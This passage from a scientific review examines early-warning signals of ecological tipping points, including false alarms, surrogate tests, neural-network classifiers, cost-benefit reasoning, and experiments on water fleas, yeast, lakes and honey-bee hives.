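To test whether this selection produces false signals, they simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching. Chance alone wiped out the population in 266 runs. They cut each of these records just before the population fell below the critical size, then computed the variance and autocorrelation in windows half as long as the record. For both indicators, high values of tau were more common in these runs than in a random sample of all runs. A second population model showed the same bias.

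This happens because a population tends to return more strongly the further it strays from equilibrium, so chance usually carries it across the border only through a quick succession of losses. The values during those losses are close to their neighbours, which raises the autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises the variance. Because they come at the end of the record, both indicators seem to trend upwards.

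Boettiger and Hastings don't count these alarms as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still more likely to recover than to die out when the alarm was raised. Raising an alarm at every similar excursion would usually be wrong. Cutting the records earlier doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows exactly where the excursion begins in a real system, and an earlier cut would also weaken genuine signals. When they fitted an equation for an approaching fold, none of the 266 records showed a significant movement towards one, but they warn that this method can suffer from the same bias. Replicated experiments avoid the bias because the researcher also sees the runs that didn't collapse.

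The high success rate of published case studies is therefore probably inflated. How inflated it is depends on how many historical shifts happened by chance, which is unknown for most kinds of system.

### False signals from a smooth trend

Some false alarms are regular enough to predict. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated six smooth growth curves and six smooth decay curves, none of which could tip. They ran each curve once with noise of constant size and once with noise proportional to the curve's value, giving 24 cases. They then computed the indicators in 500-step windows of each 10,000-step run, without removing the trend. Standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose clearly in 11 of the 24 cases.

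Their quadratic growth curve shows why. It rises from 0 to 1, ever more steeply, with noise whose standard deviation stays at 0.01. The curve is almost flat in the first window, so the standard deviation there is 0.01 and the autocorrelation is close to zero. In the last window it climbs by nearly 0.1. This climb counts as variation around the window's average, so the standard deviation rises to about 0.03 and the autocorrelation to about 0.89, although the noise hasn't changed. A straight line climbs equally far in every window, and with constant noise it gave no false signal.

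Exponential and logistic growth also gave false signals under constant noise, and Jäger and Füllsack note that economies and populations often follow such curves. Rescaling the data didn't help, but all three methods they tried for removing the trend eliminated every false signal. Both indicators also rose in the record of global surface temperature until Jäger and Füllsack subtracted a moving average.

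Removing the trend is already a standard step, so this finding counts against analyses that skip it much more than against the indicators. But Jäger and Füllsack leave open whether removing the trend can also erase genuine signals. Published studies are a poor guide here, because researchers rarely publish a search that found nothing. Removing the trend also doesn't help with false signals that come from the fluctuations, such as disturbances that become more persistent.

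### Testing a trend against artificial records

An indicator can trend upwards by chance even after detrending, because neighbouring windows overlap. The standard significance test for Kendall's tau does not account for this overlap. Boettiger and Hastings point out that with enough data the test will always show a significant trend, whether or not there is a signal.

Analysts compare the real record with surrogates, which are artificial records with no transition built in. If only 2% of the surrogates have a trend at least as strong as the real record's, the p-value is 0.02. The p-value depends on which properties the surrogates share with the real record.

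The easiest way to make a surrogate is to shuffle the values, but this removes the autocorrelation. In a stable system with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, neighbouring values are so alike that a window of 500 values gives only as much information about the variance as roughly 52 independent values would. The variances of two separate windows will typically differ by about 28% by chance, compared with about 9% in the shuffled records. A rise of 25% would therefore look highly significant against shuffled records but ordinary against surrogates that keep the autocorrelation.

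According to Du Plessis and colleagues, phase randomisation is the most common way to generate surrogates. It splits the record into waves of different frequencies, keeps the size of each wave and shifts them randomly in time, which preserves the autocorrelation of the record as a whole. Block bootstrapping reassembles the record from randomly chosen stretches, which preserves the autocorrelation within each stretch. Analysts can also simulate surrogates from a fitted equation. Ben-Yami and others have argued that an equation in which each value depends on the previous two may work better than phase randomisation, especially for records with gaps.

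Even with a good surrogate, a p-value of 0.05 means only that a stable system of the assumed type would show a trend at least this strong 5% of the time. Reading it as a 5% chance that the alarm is false would repeat the prosecutor's fallacy.

### Neural networks trained on simulated collapses

Simulations can also supply the many examples a neural network needs to learn its own warning signal. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, generated a large library of random two-variable systems. Some were approaching a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation, and others were approaching none. The network received only the part of each simulated time series before any bifurcation and learned to sort the series into these four classes. One layer of the network detects short patterns, and the next tracks how they recur.

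On simulations not used in training, the network achieved an F1 score of 88.2% for series of 1,500 points and 84.2% for series of 500. The F1 score combines the share of positive classifications that are correct with the share of real cases found.

A network can in principle outperform variance and autocorrelation because those measures mainly reflect how steep the valley is near its bottom. As the valley flattens, noise pushes the system further up the sides, where the valley's shape also affects the data. That shape differs between bifurcations, so a network that detects its effects on the data can predict both whether a change is coming and what kind.

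Bury and colleagues tested the network on 268 series from three models and three real systems that it had not trained on. The real data covered past climate shifts, episodes of oxygen loss in the Mediterranean and a heated tube in which the air starts to oscillate. The network clearly beat both standard indicators in six of eight ROC curve comparisons. For the climate shifts, it did about as well as autocorrelation. For the number of infected people in an epidemic model, all three methods were close to chance. The network also usually identified the right type of bifurcation.

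The result is impressive for the models but weaker for the real systems, because the team chose datasets in which earlier researchers had reported slowing down before the shifts. That choice favoured records with a signal to find. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) reports that another network trained on simple models reliably predicted real shifts in climate and animal populations. A classifier of this sort later failed on lake data.

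A more recent network, described by Zhuge, Li and Chen in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2025), predicts when a system will tip and can use irregularly spaced measurements, which the standard indicators can't handle directly. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) covers models of the Atlantic overturning circulation in which a threshold, noise and a fast-changing driver can all contribute to tipping. Its network gives a running probability of tipping from a single record. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) uses networks that adapt to examples supplied with the new record, without retraining. According to Du Plessis and colleagues, this allows networks trained only on bifurcations to predict rate-induced and noise-induced tipping with reasonable skill.

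In noise-induced tipping, if the driver is constant and the noise has no memory, a system's past adds nothing to what its present state already shows about its future. A network that successfully predicts such a collapse from the record may therefore only have recognised that random shocks are already pushing the system towards the tipping point. The same kind of chance movement misled the indicators in the simulations of chance collapses, and it leaves very little time to act.

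False alarms are the main weakness of these networks, and Du Plessis and colleagues report that they are especially likely in cases unlike the training data. A classifier has to assign every record to one of the classes it was trained on. If all the stable systems in its training set had steady noise, it had no examples showing that a system can also be stable when its noise grows more persistent or the measuring instrument changes. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore consider a representative set of non-tipping examples crucial for any classifier in real use.

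Deciding whether to remove the trend from the data is also difficult. Leaving it in may help a network when the driver changes quickly, but it can cause false signals, as the growth curves showed. The networks' confidence is hard to interpret too, because they sometimes give a 100% probability of tipping several steps ahead, when the driver could still turn back.

### How many alarms are true

How much to trust an alarm depends on both the indicator's error rates and the base rate, which is how often transitions occur among the systems being watched.

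Suppose 2% of 1,000 lakes will tip within the next 20 years, and an indicator catches 80% of transitions with a false positive rate of 10%. The indicator raises an alarm for 16 of the 20 lakes that will tip and for 98 of the 980 stable ones. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14%, are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to 1.6%.

An alarm still carries information, since it raises the probability of a shift from 2% to 14%. If the indicator stays quiet, the probability drops to about 0.5%, because 4 of the 886 remaining lakes will tip. The table applies the same calculation to some of the error rates that Boettiger and Hastings found:

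| Indicator | Transitions caught | False positive rate | True alarms if 2% tip | True alarms if 20% tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 10% | 14% | 67% |
| Likelihood, simulated population | 61% | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Variance, simulated population | 25% | 5% | 9% | 56% |
| Variance, water fleas | 5% | 5% | 2% | 20% |

Du Plessis and colleagues warn that the AUC can mislead when tipping cases are rare. The AUC compares pairs of tipping and non-tipping cases, so it doesn't depend on how common each kind is. An indicator with the same excellent AUC can therefore give mostly true alarms where tipping is common and mostly false ones where it is rare. For a real system, the base rate of tipping has to come from models, records of the distant past or expert judgement, and it is often little more than a guess.

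Watching more indicators makes false alarms more likely. If twenty independent indicators each have a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a stable system is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Cutting each indicator's rate to 0.25% would lower that chance to about 5%, but each indicator would then detect fewer transitions.

Another option is to wait until three of the twenty indicators give an alarm, which would happen by chance in about 8% of stable systems. That figure also assumes the indicators are independent, but indicators computed from the same record tend to rise together, so three alarms at once are weaker evidence than they seem. An analyst who tries several window lengths and reports only the most striking result also raises the risk of a false alarm, even with a single indicator.

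### When acting on an alarm pays

No observation can disprove a forecast that a system will tip "eventually", so Du Plessis and colleagues require a time horizon, such as tipping within 20 years. The extrapolation by Ashwin and colleagues can then raise an alarm if the squared recovery rate projected for the end of the horizon is below a chosen level. If the squared rate is now 1 and is falling by 0.03 a year, it will be 0.4 in 20 years. An alarm level of zero would give no warning, but a more cautious level of 0.5 would. Each alarm level corresponds to a point on the ROC curve.

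A shorter horizon also lowers the base rate, so short-range warnings of rare events need extremely low false positive rates. If 2% of lakes tip within 20 years, only about 0.1% tip in a typical year. With a false positive rate of 10%, even an indicator that caught every collapse due within the next year would be right in only 1% of its alarms.

A horizon also lets forecasters give probabilities and check them later. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the system tipped and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. In the example, a forecaster who ignored the indicator and gave every lake a 2% chance of tipping would score 0.0196. One who gave 14% after an alarm and 0.5% otherwise would score 0.0177. The indicator improves the score by only about a tenth, even though its error rates seem respectable.

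A modest improvement can still be useful, depending on the costs. Suppose an action costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the shift came. If the probability of the shift is p, the expected loss without the action is p times L, so acting is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. At 14%, the action is worthwhile if it costs less than about a seventh of the loss it would avoid.

Suppose the collapse of a lake would cost 100 million euros, and an action costing 5 million would prevent it. Acting is then worthwhile only if the risk of collapse is above 5%. Without an indicator, the 2% risk doesn't justify acting, and the expected loss is 2 million per lake. If the authorities act on every alarm, they spend an average of 0.57 million per lake on action and lose an average of 0.4 million to collapses that the indicator misses. The total is 0.97 million, less than half the expected loss without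 an indicator, even though 86% of the alarms are false.

The authorities should ignore the alarm if the action costs 20 million, and should act even without an alarm if it costs 0.4 million. The indicator should therefore change their decision only when the action costs between about 0.5% and 14% of the loss it avoids. Du Plessis and colleagues make the same point about actions that cost nothing, for which no warning system is needed.

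Costs also determine the best alarm threshold. For the nine lakes at the start, with a 2% base rate and a loss of 100 million, the strict threshold of 0.85 is narrowly the cheapest of the three if action costs 5 million. If action costs 1 million, the lenient threshold of 0.15 is clearly the cheapest. Boettiger and Hastings object to the usual 5% significance level because it implies that missing a catastrophe is better than raising a false alarm.

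Whether a warning is worth acting on also depends on timing. Du Plessis and colleagues divide the delay after a warning into the time needed to decide and the time before the action takes effect. If the system tips during this delay, an action meant to prevent the shift can fail completely, while preparations for living with it may still limit the damage. A late action avoids less of the loss, which raises the ratio of cost to avoided loss. If the 5 million euros prevented only a third of the damage, the ratio would be 15%, and an alarm with a 14% chance of being true would no longer justify the expense. Waiting for a clearer signal reduces false alarms but leaves less time to decide and act.

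All these calculations assume that the risk doesn't depend on the forecast, but people react to published warnings and can also react to the absence of one. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues (2025), in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, model a decision-maker who doesn't know where the tipping point lies and receives a warning once an indicator passes a trigger value. The system gives useful information about where the tipping point lies, but when no warning comes, the decision-maker may reasonably conclude that it is still some way off and take more risk, which makes crossing it more likely. In the lake example, the absence of a warning lowers the risk from 2% to 0.5% only if the farmers upstream don't respond by using more fertiliser.

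## Laboratory and whole-ecosystem experiments

Researchers have tested the signals by deliberately pushing some living systems towards collapse while keeping similar ones under constant conditions to check for false alarms. Since 2010, they have done this with systems including water fleas, yeast and whole lakes.

### Populations in the laboratory

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gave some populations of water fleas (small freshwater crustaceans) less and less food and gave control populations a steady supply. According to the University of Georgia's *Study may help predict extinction tipping point for species*, the underfed populations reached their tipping point after about 300 days, and the last of them died out on day 416. The control populations survived.

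All four indicators that Drake and Griffen computed showed signs of the approaching tipping point, as early as 110 days (about eight generations) beforehand. The controls showed no such pattern. But the signals were harder to read without the controls for comparison, because the populations were still settling when the food cuts began.

The water fleas probably went through a gradual transcritical bifurcation, so counting them might also have given warning. For *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) wanted a population with a fold bifurcation, so they chose budding yeast growing on sucrose. Yeast cells break sucrose down outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar its neighbours have released. A population of medium density therefore grows about 40% faster than a sparse one.

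Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium and discarded the rest, which has the same effect as a death rate. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one cell in 750, so the population had to double about nine and a half times by the next day to maintain its size. They started cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, the populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, they survived only if they started above a critical density. At higher factors, they all collapsed.

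These results showed both the stable population size and the threshold below which populations collapse. The two moved closer together as the dilution factor rose, as they do near a fold bifurcation. Field researchers usually have to assume that such a fold exists. A one-day dose of salt confirmed that the range of population sizes that could recover was shrinking. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher factors, which had been stable until then, died out.

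To measure the warning signals, the researchers tracked at least 46 replicate cultures at each fixed dilution factor for five days. As the cultures approached the fold, the standard deviation of their density more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) more than quadrupled. Both began to rise at a dilution factor of around 1,000. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from under two days to more than a week, equivalent to a rise in day-to-day autocorrelation from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Skewness showed no systematic change. In the researchers' simulations, both sides of the valley flattened, so the fluctuations became less lopsided.

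This is the cleanest demonstration of critical slowing down before a fold in a living system, but two details limit what it shows about forecasting. First, the coefficient of variation rose about twice as much as the standard deviation, which implies that the average density fell by very roughly half, so here too a simple count would have shown a decline. Second, the 46 copies took the place of a long record, supplying at least 184 pairs of consecutive days within one week. A single population would need half a year to supply as many, and outside the laboratory the driver would keep changing during that time.

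Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, measured recovery directly in a cyanobacterium, a photosynthetic microbe that is harmed by too much light. A dense culture shades itself, but above a critical light level this protection fails and the culture collapses. They disturbed the culture slightly at different light levels and found that it recovered more slowly the closer it was to the critical level. Autocorrelation also rose. They concluded that chance makes the date of a collapse unpredictable, but that indicators of slowing down might help rank systems from resilient to fragile.

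### Two experiments on whole lakes

A lake is exposed to weather, contains many interacting species and has no identical copies. In the experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) changed the food web of one small lake and left a nearby one alone. The lakes are in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, as team member Seekell (2023) notes.

Peter Lake, the experimental lake, was full of small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. It also held 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake contained about 1,280 young ones. As these grew, the small fish bunched together and then dwindled, larger zooplankton became more common, and the amount of algae fluctuated. By mid-August 2010, Peter Lake resembled the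 reference lake, where bass had dominated throughout.

The team measured chlorophyll, which shows how much algae the water contains, and computed each indicator from the previous 28 days of data. For most of 2009 and early 2010, variance was high in Peter Lake, at times far above that in the reference lake. For several weeks in July 2009, the recovery rate was close to zero and the autocorrelation close to one. Before the experiment, chlorophyll had varied slightly less in Peter Lake than in the reference lake, so the gap was new. Weather is an unlikely cause because both lakes shared it.

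Carpenter and colleagues report that the signals appeared more than a year before the transition was complete, but the food web was already reorganising when they appeared. The researchers also did not know the mechanism or locate a tipping point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fluctuations in a real lake change during a shift, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the shift before it began. Carpenter and colleagues write that they had created "ideal conditions" for detection, with a driver that moved slowly compared with the plankton, frequent measurements and a reference lake. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter adds that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical everywhere.

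A later experiment tested whether people could act on a warning in time. Researchers gradually added phosphorus and nitrogen to a small Michigan lake (WisContext, *Study Shows Possible Way To Head Off Algal Blooms*, 2016), left a second lake unfertilised and fertilised a third continuously. They stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when measurements there crossed limits they had set in advance. According to the University of Virginia, the algae in that lake soon declined to about the level of the unfertilised lake, while the third lake developed a large bloom. Michael Pace, who led the study, said the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017), Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues reported that before an induced bloom, the differences between places in the lake changed as theory predicts. They saw no such change in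 an unfertilised lake.

Acting on the warning seems to have worked in this experiment, but with only one lake per treatment, chance differences between the lakes could also explain the result. A simpler rule, such as stopping the nutrients once the algae reached a set level, might also have been enough. The researchers could cut off the nutrients immediately, which nobody can do with runoff from farms across a valley. Pace said the approach depends on being able to reduce nutrients or treat the algae quickly, and in the University of Virginia (2017) release he added that it would be better to cut nutrients from the start.

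### When two drivers change at once

Each of these experiments changed one driver, but real populations usually face several. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, again used yeast and tested two drivers separately, raising the dilution factor by 10% a day in one experiment and cutting the sucrose by 20% a day in the other. The populations passed their tipping points around day 16 and day 20, respectively. The coefficient of variation rose clearly before both collapses, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 under dilution and 0.59 under sucrose loss, while populations in constant conditions showed no trend. Autocorrelation showed a weaker trend (0.27 and 0.09) that was not statistically significant in either case, even with 20 copies of each population.

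The signals were stronger under dilution because, for the same reduction in the largest loss the population could survive, dilution slowed the yeast's recovery more than reduced sucrose did. Warning signals respond to the recovery rate, while a conservation manager may care more about the survivable loss, which is the distance from the valley bottom to the hilltop. Both are measures of a population's safety, and both fall to zero at a fold, but one can fall faster than the other on the way there.

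Dai, Korolev and Gore then used a model of the yeast to simulate one driver getting worse while the other improved. They lowered the population that the medium could support from 176,000 to 52,800 cells per microlitre and eased the dilution factor from 1,000 to 600. The simulated population could survive only smaller losses, but it recovered faster. Variation and autocorrelation would therefore fall as the population became more fragile. They suggest that the same could happen to a wild species that is losing habitat while people are killing fewer of its members.

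This can happen in a simplified version of another of their models, in which a population x grows according to dx/dt = rx − cx², where r is its growth rate when small and c is the strength of crowding. The population settles at r/c and recovers from small disturbances at the rate r. If r rises from 1 to 1.2 and c rises from 1 to 3, the population falls from 1 to 0.4, so a loss of 0.4 is now enough to wipe it out. Yet the variance, σ²/2r, falls by 17%. An analyst who looked only at the fluctuations would conclude that the population was safer, although a count would reveal the problem.

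The recovery rate and the survivable loss can't keep moving in opposite directions all the way to a fold, because close to it both must fall. But a bad winter may wipe out a population with little tolerance for losses before it gets that close. The opposing-driver result comes only from simulation, so nobody yet knows how common the problem is in living populations.

### Honey bees and three separate tests

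*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse. Can the system undergo the kind of shift that slowing down precedes? Can anyone detect the slowing with data they could realistically collect? Does the signal show which colonies will collapse, early enough to be useful?

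In theory, critical slowing down should precede the collapse of a bee colony. Proverbio and colleagues analysed three models of a hive. In the simplest, the queen lays eggs, young bees work inside the hive and later become foragers, and the foragers die at a certain rate. As that rate rises, the colony shrinks, and at a critical rate it reaches zero. This is a transcritical bifurcation, so the colony should recover more slowly from disturbances as it approaches the critical rate. A single bee's health might also have a tipping point, because it depends on feedbacks with parasites, pathogens and toxins. But measuring a bee's health reliably currently requires killing the bee, so nobody could track any warning signal over time.

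To answer the second question, they simulated the simplest model at a series of rising forager death rates and looked for a trend in variance and autocorrelation. With a year of data, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they sampled the colony. Significant trends needed about 1,600 days, more than four years, whereas a mite infestation can destroy a colony within one or two years. The full data requirement is even larger, because 1,600 days is the length of the record at each death rate and they computed each trend from ten such records, or about 16,000 days of data.

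In 2018, researchers in northern Italy set up two groups of five honeybee hives, 4 kilometres apart. They treated one group against the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* and left the other exposed to it. All five treated colonies survived, but four of the five infested ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Bees keep their hive near 35°C in summer, so an unsteady or falling temperature might be a sign that the colony is weakening.

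Variance and autocorrelation in the daily averages often rose over time, particularly in the infested hives. Someone who had seen only the collapsing colonies could have reported a success. But the indicators often rose in the healthy hives too, and the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was poor:

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
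| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain mean did best in both datasets, which fits a model in which the colony dwindles before it dies, but ten hives are too few to establish even that ranking. If each hive counts once, the AUC of an indicator with no predictive value would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.19, and all six values lie within that distance of 0.5. With this much uncertainty, the study can't rule out a modestly useful indicator either. All the infested hives also stood at one site and all the treated ones at the other, so even a perfect score might have reflected only the presence of mites or a difference between the sites.

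The alarm dates reported by Proverbio and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that an imperfect alert a month early could still help a beekeeper. They chose the alarm level for the mean that best balanced hits against false alarms. In the 20-minute data, the alarm went off in all ten hives, with a median date of 20 September for the infested hives and 23 September for the treated ones. In the daily data, it missed two of the four colonies that collapsed and went off in all five treated hives. The exact dates of collapse are unknown because inspectors counted the bees only about once a month, so nobody can say how early the correct alarms were.

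The poor results may be due as much to the choice of temperature as the measure as to the behavior of the colonies. In several hives, the temperature stayed steady between August and October while the number of bees fell. The temperature fluctuations were also strongly persistent throughout, so their persistence had little room to rise. Counting the bees directly and frequently might work better, but no reliable automatic method exists yet.

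### From manipulated systems to unmanipulated ones

The lead times in these experiments are hard to compare, because they run to different events:

| System | Driver | Comparison | Earliest reported warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water fleas | Less food | Steadily fed populations | 110 days before the tipping point |
| Yeast (2015) | More dilution | Constant dilution | At least 3 days before the tipping point |
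| Cyanobacteria | Stronger light | Other light levels | Slower recovery, but no date |
| Peter Lake | More bass | Lake already dominated by bass | Over a year before the shift was complete |
| Fertilised lake | More nutrients | Unfertilised and continuously fertilised lakes | Over two weeks before the bloom |
| Honey bees | Mites | Treated hives | Unknown |

The lead times also depended partly on how fast the experimenters chose to move the driver. In the 2012 yeast experiment, the fluctuations began to grow at a dilution factor of about 1,000, and the fold lay near 1,600. Covering that distance would take five days if the factor rose by 10% a day and 47 days if it rose by 1%. A laboratory lead time therefore can't be applied to a lake or a fishery unless we know how fast the driver moves there.

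Researchers can gather some field evidence without driving the whole system towards collapse. Van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues (2017), in *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, used aerial images and transplanted vegetation to show that marsh plants recover more slowly where the tide floods them more. They favour measuring recovery directly over inferring it from fluctuations. Other signs may be easier to read than variance. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, gradually polluted the water of a single-celled organism, *Paramecium caudatum*, and found that its behaviour changed first, starting with how fast it swam. However, someone has to know which behaviour to watch in each species.

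The experiments leave little doubt that critical slowing down occurs in living systems. Different teams have deliberately produced it in several organisms, and most controls kept under constant conditions showed no sign of it. But the experiments cannot show that an unmanipulated system will display it in time. The experimenters knew which driver was changing, kept the change slow, and had replicates or a neighbouring lake for comparison. Most field records have none of these advantages. O'Brien and colleagues found that the signals had only limited use in lakes that had not been manipulated in this way.

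## Long-term records of lakes and other ecosystems

Lake managers and foresters usually have a single record of the system they manage, often collected for another purpose. The best-known success with such a record comes from Lake Erhai in Yunnan, south-western China, which shifted to a turbid, nutrient-rich state around 2001.

### Flickering in Lake Erhai

Erhai is deeper than the shallow lakes described at the start and has a different feedback. Nutrients feed algae, the rotting algae use up the oxygen in the deep water, and without oxygen the sediment releases more nutrients.

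In *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition*, Wang and colleagues (2012) traced the lake's history using diatoms, single-celled algae whose glassy shells survive in the mud. Different species prefer different conditions, so the mix of shells in each layer shows what the lake was like when that layer formed. Between 10 and 30 years before the shift, the variance of the diatom record began to rise, while its autocorrelation and skewness fell.

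Wang and colleagues concluded that the lake had been flickering, because critical slowing down would have raised the autocorrelation. If a lake jumps to its other state and back between samples, neighbouring samples can differ widely, which raises the variance and lowers the autocorrelation. Their mathematical model of the lake produced the same pattern.

Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, replied that the pattern may come more from how the team processed the data than from the diatoms. This is a serious possibility because deeper layers of sediment are more compressed, so a slice of the same thickness covers more years. Doncaster, Alonso Chávez and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning of critical transitions in biodiversity from compositional disorder*, write that the standard indicators need equal time steps, which lake sediments often can't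 provide at high resolution. Analysts can estimate the missing years by interpolation, but Asena, Perry and Wilmshurst (2024), in *Information loss in palaeoecological data from process and observer error*, warn that this can create statistical artefacts and false positives.

Suppose, for example, that a lake never changes and its diatom mix varies randomly from year to year, with a variance of 1 and no autocorrelation. Recent layers give a value for every year but older layers only for every fourth year, so the analyst fills the gaps by drawing straight lines between the older values. The older part of the record then has a variance of about 0.69 and an autocorrelation of 0.91, compared with 1 and 0 in the recent part. A sliding window would show variance rising and autocorrelation falling, as at Erhai, even though this lake never flickered. Such a record is nonstationary, which means that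 its average, its variability or the way it is measured changes for reasons other than an approaching transition.

Wang's team published a reply. Langdon, Dearing and colleagues, including Wang, later reported in *Identifying and anticipating tipping points in lake ecosystems* (2016) that the 2001 shift appears with both equally and unequally spaced samples. This is good evidence for the shift, but the critics had questioned the flickering before it. Langdon's team also conceded that researchers can't yet identify early-warning signals with confidence.

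It is also unclear what kind of shift Erhai went through. Langdon and colleagues write that monitoring data from before and after 2001 made it possible to reconstruct two stable states with hysteresis. But Doncaster and colleagues, a group that includes all four of those researchers, wrote in a paper published the same year that there is too little information on the drivers or on hysteresis to identify the type of transition.

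Doncaster and colleagues propose a signal that is less sensitive to unequal time steps. They measure how unpredictable the mix of species is across 15 successive layers, and correlate this unpredictability with the diversity of the newest layer. In their simulation, the correlation was negative while slow-breeding but strongly competitive species prevailed, and turned positive when fast-breeding "weedy" species replaced them. In Erhai and a second Chinese lake, Taibai, the correlation switched from positive to negative up to three decades before the shift. The researchers compared these lakes with a third, Longgan, that had no such transition. This comparison is useful, but a single lake isn't enough to estimate a false positive rate.

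### The success rate in published papers

The survey that Dakos and colleagues published in 2024 gives the broadest count of results from real data. Of the 887 publications they found, 229 applied at least one early-warning signal to real data, in fields from ecology and climate to medicine and finance. They recorded how each paper described its own results:

| Reported result | Share of papers |
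|---|---|
| Warning found | 67.8% |
| Mixed, across several signals or datasets | 24.7% |
| Inconclusive | 4.8% |
| No warning, or the opposite of the expected one | 3.4% |

That is about 155 successes and 8 failures. Dakos and colleagues call the result impressively positive but give reasons for caution. Many of the systems were simple or under laboratory control. Most of the researchers already knew that a tipping point had occurred, which risks the selection bias behind the prosecutor's fallacy. Journals also favour positive results, and the papers used different statistical tests and standards for declaring a warning.

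Publication bias alone could produce a score like this. Suppose a signal appears before 40 of 100 shifts, and researchers publish all 40 successes but only 20 of the 60 failures. Two thirds of the published cases would then be successes. Researchers don't know how many failures remain unpublished, so they can't correct the 67.8% for them.

Dakos and colleagues' score counts papers, so it doesn't show how often a signal works when someone tries it. A paper that found a signal in two of five lakes, for example, would count once, as mixed. Yet they also describe the score as meaning that signals detected a tipping point almost 70% of the times they were used.

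The papers in the survey used 65 kinds of signal, 44 of them only once. Variance and autocorrelation, the most common, gave every type of result, while the less common signals gave mostly positive ones. Dakos and colleagues suggest that a signal designed for a particular system may work better there. This is plausible, but a signal that researchers designed around a known shift is also likely to detect that shift, whether or not it would predict the next one.

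### A test that included lakes without a critical transition

O'Brien and colleagues avoided much of this selection by analysing records whether or not they ended in a transition. They used plankton counts from nine lakes in Europe, Asia and North America, and treated algae and zooplankton separately, which gave 18 records.

O'Brien and colleagues classed a record as a critical transition if it had an abrupt break over time, a matching break when plotted against water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus, and values that fell into two distinct groups. Four records met all three criteria. They then cut the data off before any shift and looked for warnings in each genus (a group of closely related species). This gave 44 series that preceded a critical transition and 242 that did not. The series covered 9 to 30 years, with a median of 17.

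The best group of methods combined several genera and used an expanding window, which adds each new measurement to all the earlier ones. It had an estimated 59% chance (95% interval 38% to 77%) of classifying a monthly series correctly and a 71% chance (47% to 87%) for a yearly one. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result is clearly better than a coin toss. The traditional sliding window applied to one genus at a time did worst, with an estimated 29% chance for yearly data.

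Even these figures are probably too high. O'Brien and colleagues tried up to 16 combinations of methods for removing trends and seasons, and kept the one that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes with transitions. Choosing the combination this way raised the chance of a correct answer by as much as 24 percentage points. A manager watching a lake that has not yet shifted could not know which combination to use.

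Overall accuracy can also be misleading, because someone who always answered "no transition" would be right for 85% of the series and never give a warning. It is more useful to look at the two kinds of series separately. The table does this for EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions, and for the most consistent of the other indicators, which tracks the most persistent combination of genera:

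| Method | Transitions caught, monthly | Others recognised, monthly | Transitions caught, yearly | Others recognised, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, original data | 92% | 20% | 88% | 6% |
| EWSNet, rescaled data | 12% | 77% | 8% | 97% |
| Most persistent combination | 62% | 49% | 70% | 52% |

With the original data, EWSNet detected nearly every transition because it gave alarms for almost every series. About 17% of its monthly alarms would be correct in this collection, where 15% of the series were heading for a transition. Rescaling the data to a common range led to fewer alarms, but the network was no better at distinguishing series that were heading for a transition from those that weren't. Three of its developers co-authored the test, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the poor results. O'Brien and colleagues did not first adapt the network to each lake, although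 its developers recommend doing so. But adapting it requires realistic simulations of the lake, and they ask whether such a model might be more useful than the warning signal.

The test was harsh in some respects. O'Brien and colleagues expected a signal from every genus, although theory predicts that only some species in a community will show slowing down. They also labelled algae and zooplankton separately. In Lake Washington, only the algae went through a critical transition, so a warning from the zooplankton counted as a mistake, even though it might have been useful to a manager. The 44 series come from just four transitions, so they provide little evidence about how well the methods would work in other lakes.

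### How common critical transitions are

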